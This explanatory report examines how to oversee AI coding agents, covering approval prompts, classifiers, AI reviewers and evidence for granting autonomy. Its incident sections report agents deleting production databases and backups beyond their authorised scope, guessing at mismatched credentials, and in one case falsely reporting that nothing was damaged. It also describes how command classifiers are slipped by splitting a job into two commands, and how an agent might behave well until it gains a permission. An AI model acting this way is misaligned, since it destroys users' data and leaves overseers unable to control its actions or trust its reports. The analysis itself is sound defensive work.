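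On 1 May 2026 Railway (2026) announced that volumes deleted through its programming interface would stay recoverable for 48 hours. Its dashboard, the website that people use, already had this delay, but the programming interface that agents were using did not. Customers had run into the difference before. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that vanished on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. PocketOS lost its database eleven days later.

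Several harnesses save snapshots of the files while the agent works. OpenCode takes one at the start and end of each step and stores it in a Git repository separate from the project's own. Mistral Vibe takes one for each user message. Pi lets the user return to an earlier point in the conversation but leaves the files as they are. Like Claude Code's checkpoints, these snapshots can't restore a database on another company's servers.

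A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was changing a website with Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems to match a written description. According to Fortune (2026), a set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Tom's Hardware explains that once Claude had the file listing the existing systems, it instructed Terraform to destroy them before building them correctly. The command deleted two websites, a database with two and a half years of course records, and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups.

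In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev blames his own reliance on the agent. Amazon's support staff restored the database in about 24 hours, after he bought a support plan that adds 10% to his bill. He has since protected his systems against deletion and now regularly tests whether he can restore the database. These tests matter because an untested backup may be incomplete, as the Supabase developer discovered.

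Undoing an action also depends on noticing it in time. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) describes a user's report from October 2026 of a deletion that ran for about 50 minutes. The user tried to stop it and was told it had stopped, but the deletion continued. Claude Code then checked that the main folders still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although the folders were empty. The recycle bin was empty too, and most of the 116 GB was lost, apart from projects with a copy on GitHub.

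Some actions can't be undone. A leaked password can't be made secret again, and a company that pays a refund twice can recover the extra money only if the customer cooperates.

### Does a more capable model cure the problem?

Some of these mistakes came from a lack of knowledge, and a stronger model should know more. Prisma's documentation warns against using one address for both databases, so a model that remembered this at the right moment would have avoided the Supabase loss. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested also broke fewer rules than older ones.

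However, the agent in that incident was running Opus 5, a leading model. Its user complained in a post collected by the AI Incident Database that weaker models had worked on the same project without ever wiping the project's database. One anecdote can't show that Opus 5 is more dangerous. Nobody has published how many sessions each model ran with access to live data, and a newer model may get harder jobs and more freedom. Without those session counts, a list of incidents also can't show whether the rate of accidents is rising or falling.

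Skill can also make a bad decision more harmful. At PocketOS the agent had to find a token in an unrelated file, recognize what it was for, and write a correct request to Railway. A weaker agent might have given up and reported that the credentials didn't match, which would have been the best outcome.

This makes counts of harmful actions hard to interpret. Suppose a newer model completed five times as many harmful actions outside its authorised scope as an older one in the same simulation. The newer model might be more inclined to try them, or only better at carrying them out.

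If both models attempted such actions equally often, but the older one succeeded one time in five and the newer one always did, the newer one would complete five times as many without being more inclined to try. The damage would be the same as if it were more inclined to exceed its scope, but the remedy would differ. A greater inclination calls for different training. If only the ability has grown, limits that used to hold because the agent was clumsy now have to stop a competent one.

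"Judgement" therefore covers two abilities that needn't improve together: knowing what a command will do, and staying within what the user asked for even when going further would finish the task. The Supabase agent seems to have lacked the first, and the Replit agent, which had written instructions, seems to have lacked the second. Better models could still be the answer, provided that "better" includes restraint and that somebody measures restraint separately from the ability to solve problems.

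More use can also cancel out the gains from better judgement. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 commands a year that delete or overwrite something. One in 10,000 has the wrong target, the agents' credentials permit half of those, and the company can undo the damage in four cases out of five. The expected number of permanent losses is

100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 a year.

A model that chose the wrong target a tenth as often would reduce the loss from one database a year to 0.1. If the company then let it run ten times as many commands, the loss would return to one a year. More commands would also offset the benefit of tighter credentials, unless those credentials made a kind of damage impossible, which a lower error rate can't do. The calculation also assumes that the backups survive. If every credential that permits the deletion also permits deleting the backups, as Grigorev's did,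 the company can't reverse any of the deletions and loses five databases a year instead of one.

In the case that CNews describes, if the message came from the harness and the deletion was running as a separate process, a better model would not have made the stop button work. Better judgement might have kept the model from issuing the command, but once the command was running, only the software around the model could end it. A developer who moves to a stronger model can expect it to misread fewer addresses, but it will also be better at finding a production password left on the laptop.

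## What each view asks people to oversee

A developer at the online shop has limited time to check an agent's work, and the views differ on how to use that time.

If code quality is the limit, somebody who knows the codebase should read every patch and question its design before merging it. This review might take half an hour per change, and it comes too late to stop the agent from altering a database while writing the patch.

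If execution is the limit, the checking has to happen before or during the action. The developer restricts what the agent can reach, and a person or a program judges the remaining risky commands before they run. The main drawback is that the agent and the developer both stop working while the agent waits for an answer. The faulty refund patch would pass all of these checks, because editing a source file is a harmless action.

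If review capacity is the limit, people should review only the work where a mistake would do serious harm. The rest can be checked by tests or other models, or left unchecked. Someone first has to sort the work by how much harm a mistake would do, and no person will review a dangerous change that is misclassified as low-risk.

A team can't assume that one careful person will check both an agent's code and its actions well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the same developer is asked to judge both within one task, and that researchers know little about whether people who review code carefully also look closely at actions.

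*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the work afterwards. Sandboxes and permission rules belong to the first form. The other three depend on the judgement of a person or a model, and there is now some data on how good that judgement is.

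### Approving the plan

Many agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they change anything. For the shop's request, the plan might be to edit the refund function, run the refund test and apply the migration to staging. The developer can read this in a minute and reply that the refund function should call `amount_paid`, before the agent has written any code. Plan approval is attractive because it covers both the design of the code and the actions the agent intends to take.

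It also replaces many small decisions with one, which is why *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists it among the ways to reduce fatigue. People seem to think harder about plans, too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Users may sometimes reject a plan because they thought of something better, not because they found a mistake, but the rejections still suggest that they read plans closely enough to have an opinion.

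Reviewing a plan misses actions the plan didn't mention. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine job in staging, and no plan for that job would have included deleting a storage volume. A plan can also be right while the command is wrong, as when the step is "apply the migration to staging" but the command uses a production address. Catching these cases requires comparing each action with the plan.

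### Approving each action

With approval prompts, people review an agent's actions before it takes them. Claude Code used to ask for approval before most edits and commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

The share of dangerous commands that people refuse is a better measure of their care than their overall approval rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

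Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after granting many harmless ones.

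Real developers may do better than the testers, who had less reason to be careful because they worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Still, even the fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so showing them fewer prompts might not have been enough to make them good at catching such commands.

Part of the problem is that most approval prompts, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, display a raw command on a single line, and the command may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that paper examined. In 80 of these, the actions went through without anyone looking at a prompt, and in 31 the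 prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

Many people respond by turning the prompts off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with only 16 participants, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and 3 said they read them carefully. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. For these users, the alternative to an automatic check is no approval at all, rather than careful human approval.

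Asking for permission less often at least makes the habit less tempting. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the company's own staff saw 84% fewer prompts when they ran Claude Code in a sandbox, because the harness prompted them only when the agent tried to reach something outside it.

### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most approvals, has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026.

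The harness first allows actions that can do little lasting harm, such as reading files. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through it and can overrule the block.

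The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool outputs, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

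Anthropic tested the two-stage classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls and let through 17% of the harmful ones, though with only 52 cases the true miss rate could be between 9% and 30%. The first stage alone let through only 6.6% of the harmful calls, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage therefore gives up some safety to block fewer harmless calls.

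In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. It treated one user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

Removing tool outputs also hides useful evidence, such as a settings file showing that an address belongs to production. Anthropic has since started supplying some of the missing facts, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

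When run on the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so putting them behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who only clicks through prompts adds almost nothing to a classifier. Investigating one unusual command for five minutes might add a lot, but the experiment didn't test that.

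Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions on high-stakes production systems.

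### Stepping in during a run

Developers can also let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move towards this with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

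Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when it matters. That may be right, but users who no longer reject unwanted actions at a prompt have more of them left to interrupt. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

The reasons for interrupting suggest that people mostly interrupt to steer the agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting can prevent a lot of wasted work, but it is much less useful against a sudden harmful action such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Few developers will watch a terminal through the longest turns, either. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.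 The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* concludes that Claude Code can now do more than one person can supervise by attention alone.

The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for confirmation before acting. These questions are a good use of a developer's time because they come when a decision is needed, but they help only if the agent recognizes that it is unsure. The PocketOS agent noticed that the credentials didn't match and guessed instead of asking.

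### Reviewing the finished patch

Approval fatigue seems to affect code review too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approvals of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change.

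The change depended on each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which counts against the explanation that the agents got better. But reviewers might also have learned which changes need a close look. Telling justified trust from habit would require planting known faults, as Anthropic did with the prompts.

Teams short of reviewers often add an AI reviewer, which costs cents and doesn't get tired. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests.

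| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Almost half of the wrong patches got through even in the best setting. Two of the three authors work for a company whose harness has an AI reviewer check every change, so the result doesn't suit their business.

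The true miss rate may be lower, because the stricter tests sometimes demand more than the issue did. One model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and that it didn't for 32. Opus at medium effort accepted one of those 6. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect the strict test checks for. As with the classifier and the user's consent, the hard part was often deciding whether a problem mattered, which depends on what the people involved want.

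There is reason to give an AI reviewer a specification. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without one, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. A reviewer from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code may also miss the same errors.

The data from Shen and colleagues allow a rough test of how far two reviewers overlap. Opus at medium effort let 26 of the 55 wrong patches through, and Haiku at high effort let 28 through. If their misses were independent, about

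55 × (26/55) × (28/55) ≈ 13

patches would have got past both. In fact 21 did. The second reviewer still helped, since Haiku turned away 5 patches that Opus had accepted, but it helped less than half as much as it would have if the two had failed independently.

Having a model from another company review code doesn't always improve it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 reviewed their own and each other's drafts, and a review could repair a failing draft or break a working one.

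| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

Codex improved its own drafts almost as much as Claude did, so self-review was useful despite any shared blind spots. But when Codex reviewed drafts by Claude, the stronger writer, it made them worse. A team that swaps reviewers for variety could therefore end up with worse code.

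*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports more discouraging results. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, reviewed pairs of implementations, one wrong and one correct, that the same model had written for the same request. Seven accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong ones. The other three were stricter but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. The reviewers had little beyond the request and the code, so the results are better evidence about review without context than about AI review in general.

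Giving a reviewer new evidence may help more than adding another model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which several models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%. For the shop, this suggests giving a reviewer the real checkout totals to compare with the refunds, instead of asking a third model to reread the patch.

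### A week at the online shop

Some invented numbers can show where the developers' time should go. Suppose the shop's agents produce 200 changes a week, 5% of them are flawed, and a flaw costs $500 on average. The expected loss from bad code is

200 × 0.05 × $500 = $5,000.

The agents also run 20,000 commands. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying data whose loss would cost the shop $1 million. The expected loss from bad commands is

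20,000 × 0.000001 × $1,000,000 = $20,000.

On these figures, the commands matter four times as much as the code. Now suppose the shop has tested its backups and can restore the data for $10,000:

20,000 × 0.000001 × $10,000 = $200.

The code now matters 25 times as much as the commands, although the agents go wrong exactly as often as before.

The next question is which checks are worth paying for. Suppose a developer's hour costs $100, reading a change takes half an hour and catches 70% of flaws, and answering a prompt takes ten seconds. Suppose also that the AI reviewer performs like Opus 5.5 at medium effort, the classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands, and people who answer every prompt catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, 160 of the shop's commands would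 be irreversible. The table assumes that a developer spends five minutes on each of these and catches 70% of the dangerous ones. The losses for commands assume that the data can't be restored, except in the last row.

| Check | Weekly cost of checking | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | | |
| None | $0 | $5,000 |
| A developer reads all 200 changes | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| An AI reviewer reads all of them, and a developer reads the 16 it rejects | $800 | $3,200 |
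| **Commands** | | |
| None | $0 | $20,000 |
| Developers answer a prompt for every command | $5,600 | $17,300 |
| A classifier judges every command | Small | $3,400 |
| A developer examines the 160 irreversible commands | $1,300 | $6,000 |
| None, but the data can be restored | Cost of the backups | $200 |

The two checks that sound most thorough take more time than they save. Reading every change catches flaws, but 190 of the 200 changes have none. Asking a person to approve every command takes 56 hours a week and misses most of the problems it is meant to catch.

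In this example, a rough AI reviewer is useful because it narrows the search. About 5 of the 16 changes it rejects are flawed, so a developer who reads only those 16 finds flaws at a much higher rate than one who reads every change. But the other five flawed changes are merged unread. The calculation also leaves out the value of having someone at the shop who understands the code.

Checking the 160 irreversible commands is worth the time only if the data can't be restored. In that case, $1,300 of checking prevents $14,000 of expected loss. If the data can be restored for $10,000, the same work prevents only $140 of expected loss. The developer would then do better to spend those hours on payment code, where a single flaw might cost $100,000, or on actions no backup can reverse, such as sending a customer's data to the wrong address.

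The advice to focus on costly mistakes also depends heavily on knowing which mistakes those are. If half of the dangerous commands are missing from the list of 160, the remaining loss rises from $6,000 to $13,000. PocketOS's volume was deleted by an ordinary web request, which someone sorting commands quickly might well have left off the list.

### Why the average can mislead

A one-in-a-million chance sounds remote, but the shop's agents run about 1,040,000 commands a year. The chance that at least one of them destroys the data is

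1 − 0.999999^1,040,000 ≈ 65%.

The shop loses an average of $20,000 a week, but it loses nothing in most weeks and $1 million in one. If it has $200,000 in the bank, that loss puts it out of business before it can make up the money in later, quiet weeks.

Two risks with the same average can therefore deserve very different treatment. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a certain cost of $10,000 have the same expected value, but most owners would much rather pay the $10,000. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, under which losing half of what one owns is equally bad at any level of wealth. An owner with $1.1 million in total would then pay up to

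$1,100,000 × (1 − (100,000/1,100,000)^0.01) ≈ $26,000

to remove the 1% chance of losing $1 million, or 2.6 times the expected loss. To remove a 1% chance of losing $10,000, the same owner would pay about $100, which is almost exactly the expected loss. The average is a good guide for losses the shop can absorb, such as most flawed patches, and a poor one for losses that could end the business.

For the same reason, a check that looks excellent on average may not be good enough. The classifier cuts the expected loss from $20,000 a week to $3,400, but the shop still has a 16% chance of losing its data within a year. If a developer also reviews the irreversible commands, and misses different ones from the classifier, the chance falls to about 5%. Few owners would accept even that risk if they could avoid it. If the shop had backups that the agents can't reach and left every command unchecked,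 it would have a 65% chance of a bad week in the year, but that week would cost it $10,000.

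## What evidence justifies letting an agent act alone

The online shop could leave many commands unchecked if it had backups that the agents can't reach, but somebody would still have to decide which commands. Trusting an agent here means dropping a check on something it does. A developer can trust an agent to edit documentation unsupervised and still refuse to let it access customer data.

People who think code quality is the limit will ask how many of the agent's past patches the maintainers merged unchanged and how many they later had to undo. People who think execution is the limit will want a log showing that the agent kept to its authorised scope, especially when something went wrong. People worried about review capacity will ask who checked the patches and the log, and will count a result only if something other than the agent confirmed it. An agent can do well on one of these measures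 and still be untested on the others. For example, an agent that has written a hundred flawless patches may never have faced a credential mismatch like the one the agent at PocketOS encountered.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has completed n runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

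(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, 300 clean runs support the claim that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 are needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce 300 clean runs at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before the runs.

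A short record of successes is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. A common rule lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, but *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) shows that ten approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. (The 3/n approximation gives 30%, but it is only accurate for larger numbers of approvals, n.) Taneja and Weber work for a company that develops software for controlling agents' actions, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

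The bound is also on the failure rate per run, and an agent that acts alone will make many runs. If the failure rate were 1%, which 300 clean runs only just rule out, the next 300 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out the same gap in tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task. Failing every attempt in the test is evidence that any single attempt is unlikely to succeed, but the agent may get a great many attempts after release.

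A team doesn't have to restart the count after one failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control programs that learn by trial and error, calculates that supporting a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. The team should fix the number of runs in advance, because if it stops whenever the results look good, it will sometimes trust an agent that was merely lucky.

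The more a failure would cost, the longer the agent's clean record must be before the shop stops reviewing its work. By the earlier calculation, review is worthwhile if more than 3.6% of ordinary changes are faulty, or more than 0.07% of changes to payment code. The shop needs about 84 clean changes to ordinary code, or 4,200 to payment code, as evidence that the rate is lower. For irreversible commands, a five-minute check costs about $8, catches 70% of dangerous commands and may save $1 million. The shop would need about 250,000 clean commands to justify dropping that check, which would take 30 years at 160 commands a week.

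Jarmak draws the same conclusion about rare, serious failures in general. If a team can't collect enough observations to detect them, even a perfect record doesn't justify giving the agent more autonomy over the action. Aviation is an extreme case. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and supporting that figure would take three billion hours without such an error. Engineers therefore also have to analyse how a system can fail and design against it. The shop could do this by giving the agent a password that doesn't work on the production database.

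### What spoils the inference

The tasks in the record may be easier than the ones the agent will do alone. If 280 of 300 clean changes corrected documentation and 20 altered payment code, the upper bound on the failure rate for payment code is 14%, not the 1% calculated from all 300. In Jarmak's example, hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords across a company's systems.

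The rule that decides which changes go unchecked can also select unusual cases. If the shop merges whatever its AI reviewer accepts, the failure rate that matters is the one among accepted changes, which may differ from the rate among all changes. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) therefore has experts grade the answers that a release rule would let through. Its method then chooses a rule to keep the error rate among those answers within a limit, with a stated chance that the chosen rule breaks the limit.

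Failures may also come in groups. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten batches of 30, and the runs in each batch share a settings file. If a wrong file would make the whole batch fail, the record contains only ten independent observations of that risk, and the upper bound on it is 26%.

A record may look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If the checks catch a share d of failures, the bound rises to

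3 / (n × d).

If reviews catch only 70% of faults, the number of clean changes needed therefore rises from 84 to 120. If the checkers are as weak as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, 300 clean approvals show only that the agent's failure rate is below about 7%. Jarmak notes that approvals by one reviewer measure the reviewer and the agent together. The reviewer may also be correcting the agent's failures. For example, if a person has to fix which customer's records each database query selects before approving it, the approval rate is 100% even though the agent would get every query wrong on its own.

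Finally, an agent's track record may come from a different version than the one now running. Pan and colleagues require evidence for the exact configuration in use, and they require retesting whatever a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow could affect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds the agent's stored memory and learned skills to that list. It also points out that permission can become inappropriate even if the agent stays the same. For example, someone might copy real customer data into the shop's staging database.

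This limits what anyone can learn from counting runs. At 200 changes a week, the shop would need almost three years to collect 30,000. Harness makers release new versions far more often than that, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues had 35 releases of one harness to compare. Discarding the whole record after every update would be too strict, since most updates probably don't affect most tasks. But the 3/n formula doesn't show how much of an old record still counts, so the shop needs a fixed set of tests to repeat after each update.

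### A ladder for the online shop

One way to organize these decisions is to increase the agent's authority in steps. The table applies the earlier numbers to the shop. The safeguards in each row stay in place for the rows below it.

| What the agent may do without a check | Evidence for allowing it | What takes the permission away |
|---|---|---|
| Read code and logs | Attempts to write, or to open customer data, fail with its credentials | It finds a password or personal data in what it can read |
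| Propose a patch | Test commands can't change anything outside the sandbox | A change outside the sandbox, or more proposals than people can handle |
| Merge low-risk changes | 120 reviewed changes of this type with no fault found and no correction by the reviewer | A fault after merging, or a risky change that was classed as low-risk |
| Deploy with rollback | Rollbacks worked in rehearsal, and monitoring caught faults that staff had planted | A failed rollback, or a fault that customers noticed first |
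| Act on production data | Staff restored a backup the agent can't reach, and the script survived deliberate crashes | A wrong write, a failed restore, or any change to the model, harness or permissions |

The evidence needed to let an agent act alone depends on the action. For merging, a record of good patches matters most. For deployment, the team mainly needs to know that it would notice a fault and could roll back the change. For work on production data, the team has to rely on access limits and backups, because it will never collect enough clean runs to show that a disaster is sufficiently unlikely. Even with those safeguards, the agent should be allowed to run only one type of script, from an account that can't delete tables.

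Jarmak recommends a separate record for each type of action, with nothing carried over between them. Each record should include proposals that people rejected or left until they expired, because a list of completed actions leaves out many failures. Jarmak also suggests testing the reviewers before each increase in the agent's autonomy, asking them which systems an action will affect and how to undo it. An often-quoted threshold of 95% unmodified approvals comes from a single practitioner's article, which gives no measurements to support it.

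Taking a permission away should be easier than granting it. One fault among the 120 changes would raise the required number to about 190. The shop should then go back to reviewing every change until it has enough, without waiting for a meeting to decide this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes continuous checks that revoke permissions automatically.

Some permissions should never be granted to an agent, however good its record is. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues for a fixed ceiling on permissions, because an agent could behave well until it gained a permission and then misuse it. Letting earned permissions expire doesn't solve this, because the agent can regain them by behaving well again. A ceiling limits the damage even if the method of judging performance is poor. Jarmak follows a similar policy, under which an agent may restart services freely but needs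 confirmation every time it deletes a branch. In Taneja and Weber's system, 13 of the 33 types of action can never become automatic.

All of this depends on recognizing what type of action a command performs. Taneja and Weber tested their own classifier by rewriting dangerous commands in eight ways that kept the effect the same, and it recognized 52% of the rewritten commands on average. It missed every case in which the agent would download a script with one command and run it with another, because neither command is dangerous alone. They designed the classifier for agents that make honest mistakes, not for attackers, but an agent can easily split a job into two commands without intending to deceive. The shop therefore still needs credentials and a sandbox that restrict the agent even when the classifier is wrong.

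### Published levels of autonomy

Several published schemes rate autonomy by level, but they measure different things. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scheme based on the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The scheme describes how a product works. One product can span several levels. For example, a chatbot that answers a question and stops is at level 1, while its research mode may work alone for a long time.

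*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead defines levels by how much accountability an organization is willing to assume. They run from A1, "hands on", to A5, "mind off". At A3, the agent acts by itself, but people can watch it, interrupt it and reverse its actions. The paper expects most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. Under this scheme, the same capable agent could have a low level at a bank and a higher one at a start-up.

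*Intelligent AI Delegation* allows standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and makes permissions for high-stakes tasks depend on the current risk, without using numbered levels. This approach is closest to the shop's ladder because permission depends more on the action than on the agent. A single level for a whole agent would be too strict for the documentation or too lax for the customer database, though it is convenient in a policy document.

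Rabanser and colleagues propose that agents should have to be more reliable the more autonomy they have, and that companies should set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves beyond a pilot. In their view, unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable when the agent only assists a person, but not when it works autonomously. They don't give thresholds, which would have to depend on the work the agent does.

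The principle is sound, but it assumes that the person supervising an agent catches its mistakes. If that person approves almost everything, the agent is nearly autonomous, whatever its official level. A company should therefore base its requirements on how many errors its reviewers catch, which it can measure by planting errors in the work they review.

### What developers trust and what they delegate

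Surveys suggest that most developers limit what their agents do alone. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and 6.6% said they would trust it with important decisions, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). The survey's 30,903 valid responses came from volunteers rather than a random sample. In a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April, reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems.

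Developers still hand over a great deal of work to agents. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least once a week and 68% daily, according to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026). IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) covers JetBrains' full report for the year, in which more than half of the working developers who used agents had done over 60% of their development tasks with them in the past month, and 58% of developers said they needed more time to review what AI produced. Uber attributes more than 70% of its change requests to agents but still has people approve work at some stages, according to Libnanews.

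So people can delegate most of the coding and still decide whether to accept the code. The review view would predict this, but people may be more cautious when answering a survey than when working, since many Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Users' trust in an agent is also poor evidence that it is reliable. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of people who used AI daily in 2025 trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily users may have learned when AI is dependable, or they may have stopped looking for mistakes. People who trusted AI from the start may also use it more. The survey can't separate these explanations, but a company can by comparing what its developers trust with the results of an independent check.

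### What vendors disclose

A small company can't collect thousands of runs before it uses an agent, so it may want to rely on the vendor's tests, but these are often not public. Staufer and colleagues searched the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025, and found no internal safety results for 25 and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card, a document on safety testing, that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

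Coding agents did comparatively well. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were among the four, and Claude Code was the only product with public information on all eight of the safety topics Staufer and colleagues examined. But the index leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, so it isn't a survey of coding agents. It also can't show how much unpublished testing companies did, and only four of the companies replied with substantive comments.

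Vendors could help by disclosing more, especially failure rates with the number and type of runs behind them, as Anthropic did for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. But vendors test their own configurations and tasks. A software shop adds its own instructions, tools and credentials, and the vendor has no record of how the agent behaves with them.

### Who answers for the action

When an agent acts alone and destroys something, a company can't discipline the agent. The easiest person to blame is whoever was on call or last clicked "approve", but that person may have had no way to prevent the damage. Jarmak argues that responsibility should go only to people with real control, meaning the authority to stop the action, access to the relevant information, working tools, and enough time to use them. If someone named as responsible lacks any of these, the company should supply it or name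 someone else. Jarmak admits the evidence for this rule is thin. It rests on a conceptual paper and a set of interviews with Tesla drivers.

A company can at least test whether the named person has real control by having them reject a harmless action and checking whether it stops. An audit of an approval queue that Jarmak had built found that some scripts bypassed the queue when a component was missing, so anyone responsible for those approvals would have been accountable for actions they couldn't block.

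The company also needs to know on whose behalf the agent acted. Jarmak describes a read-only data service in which every request carries the identity of the person using the agent, so the log identifies that person and the agent gets no access that the person lacks. An agent that can change data should instead have its own restricted account, for the reason the Kiro outage showed, and the company should record who started each run.

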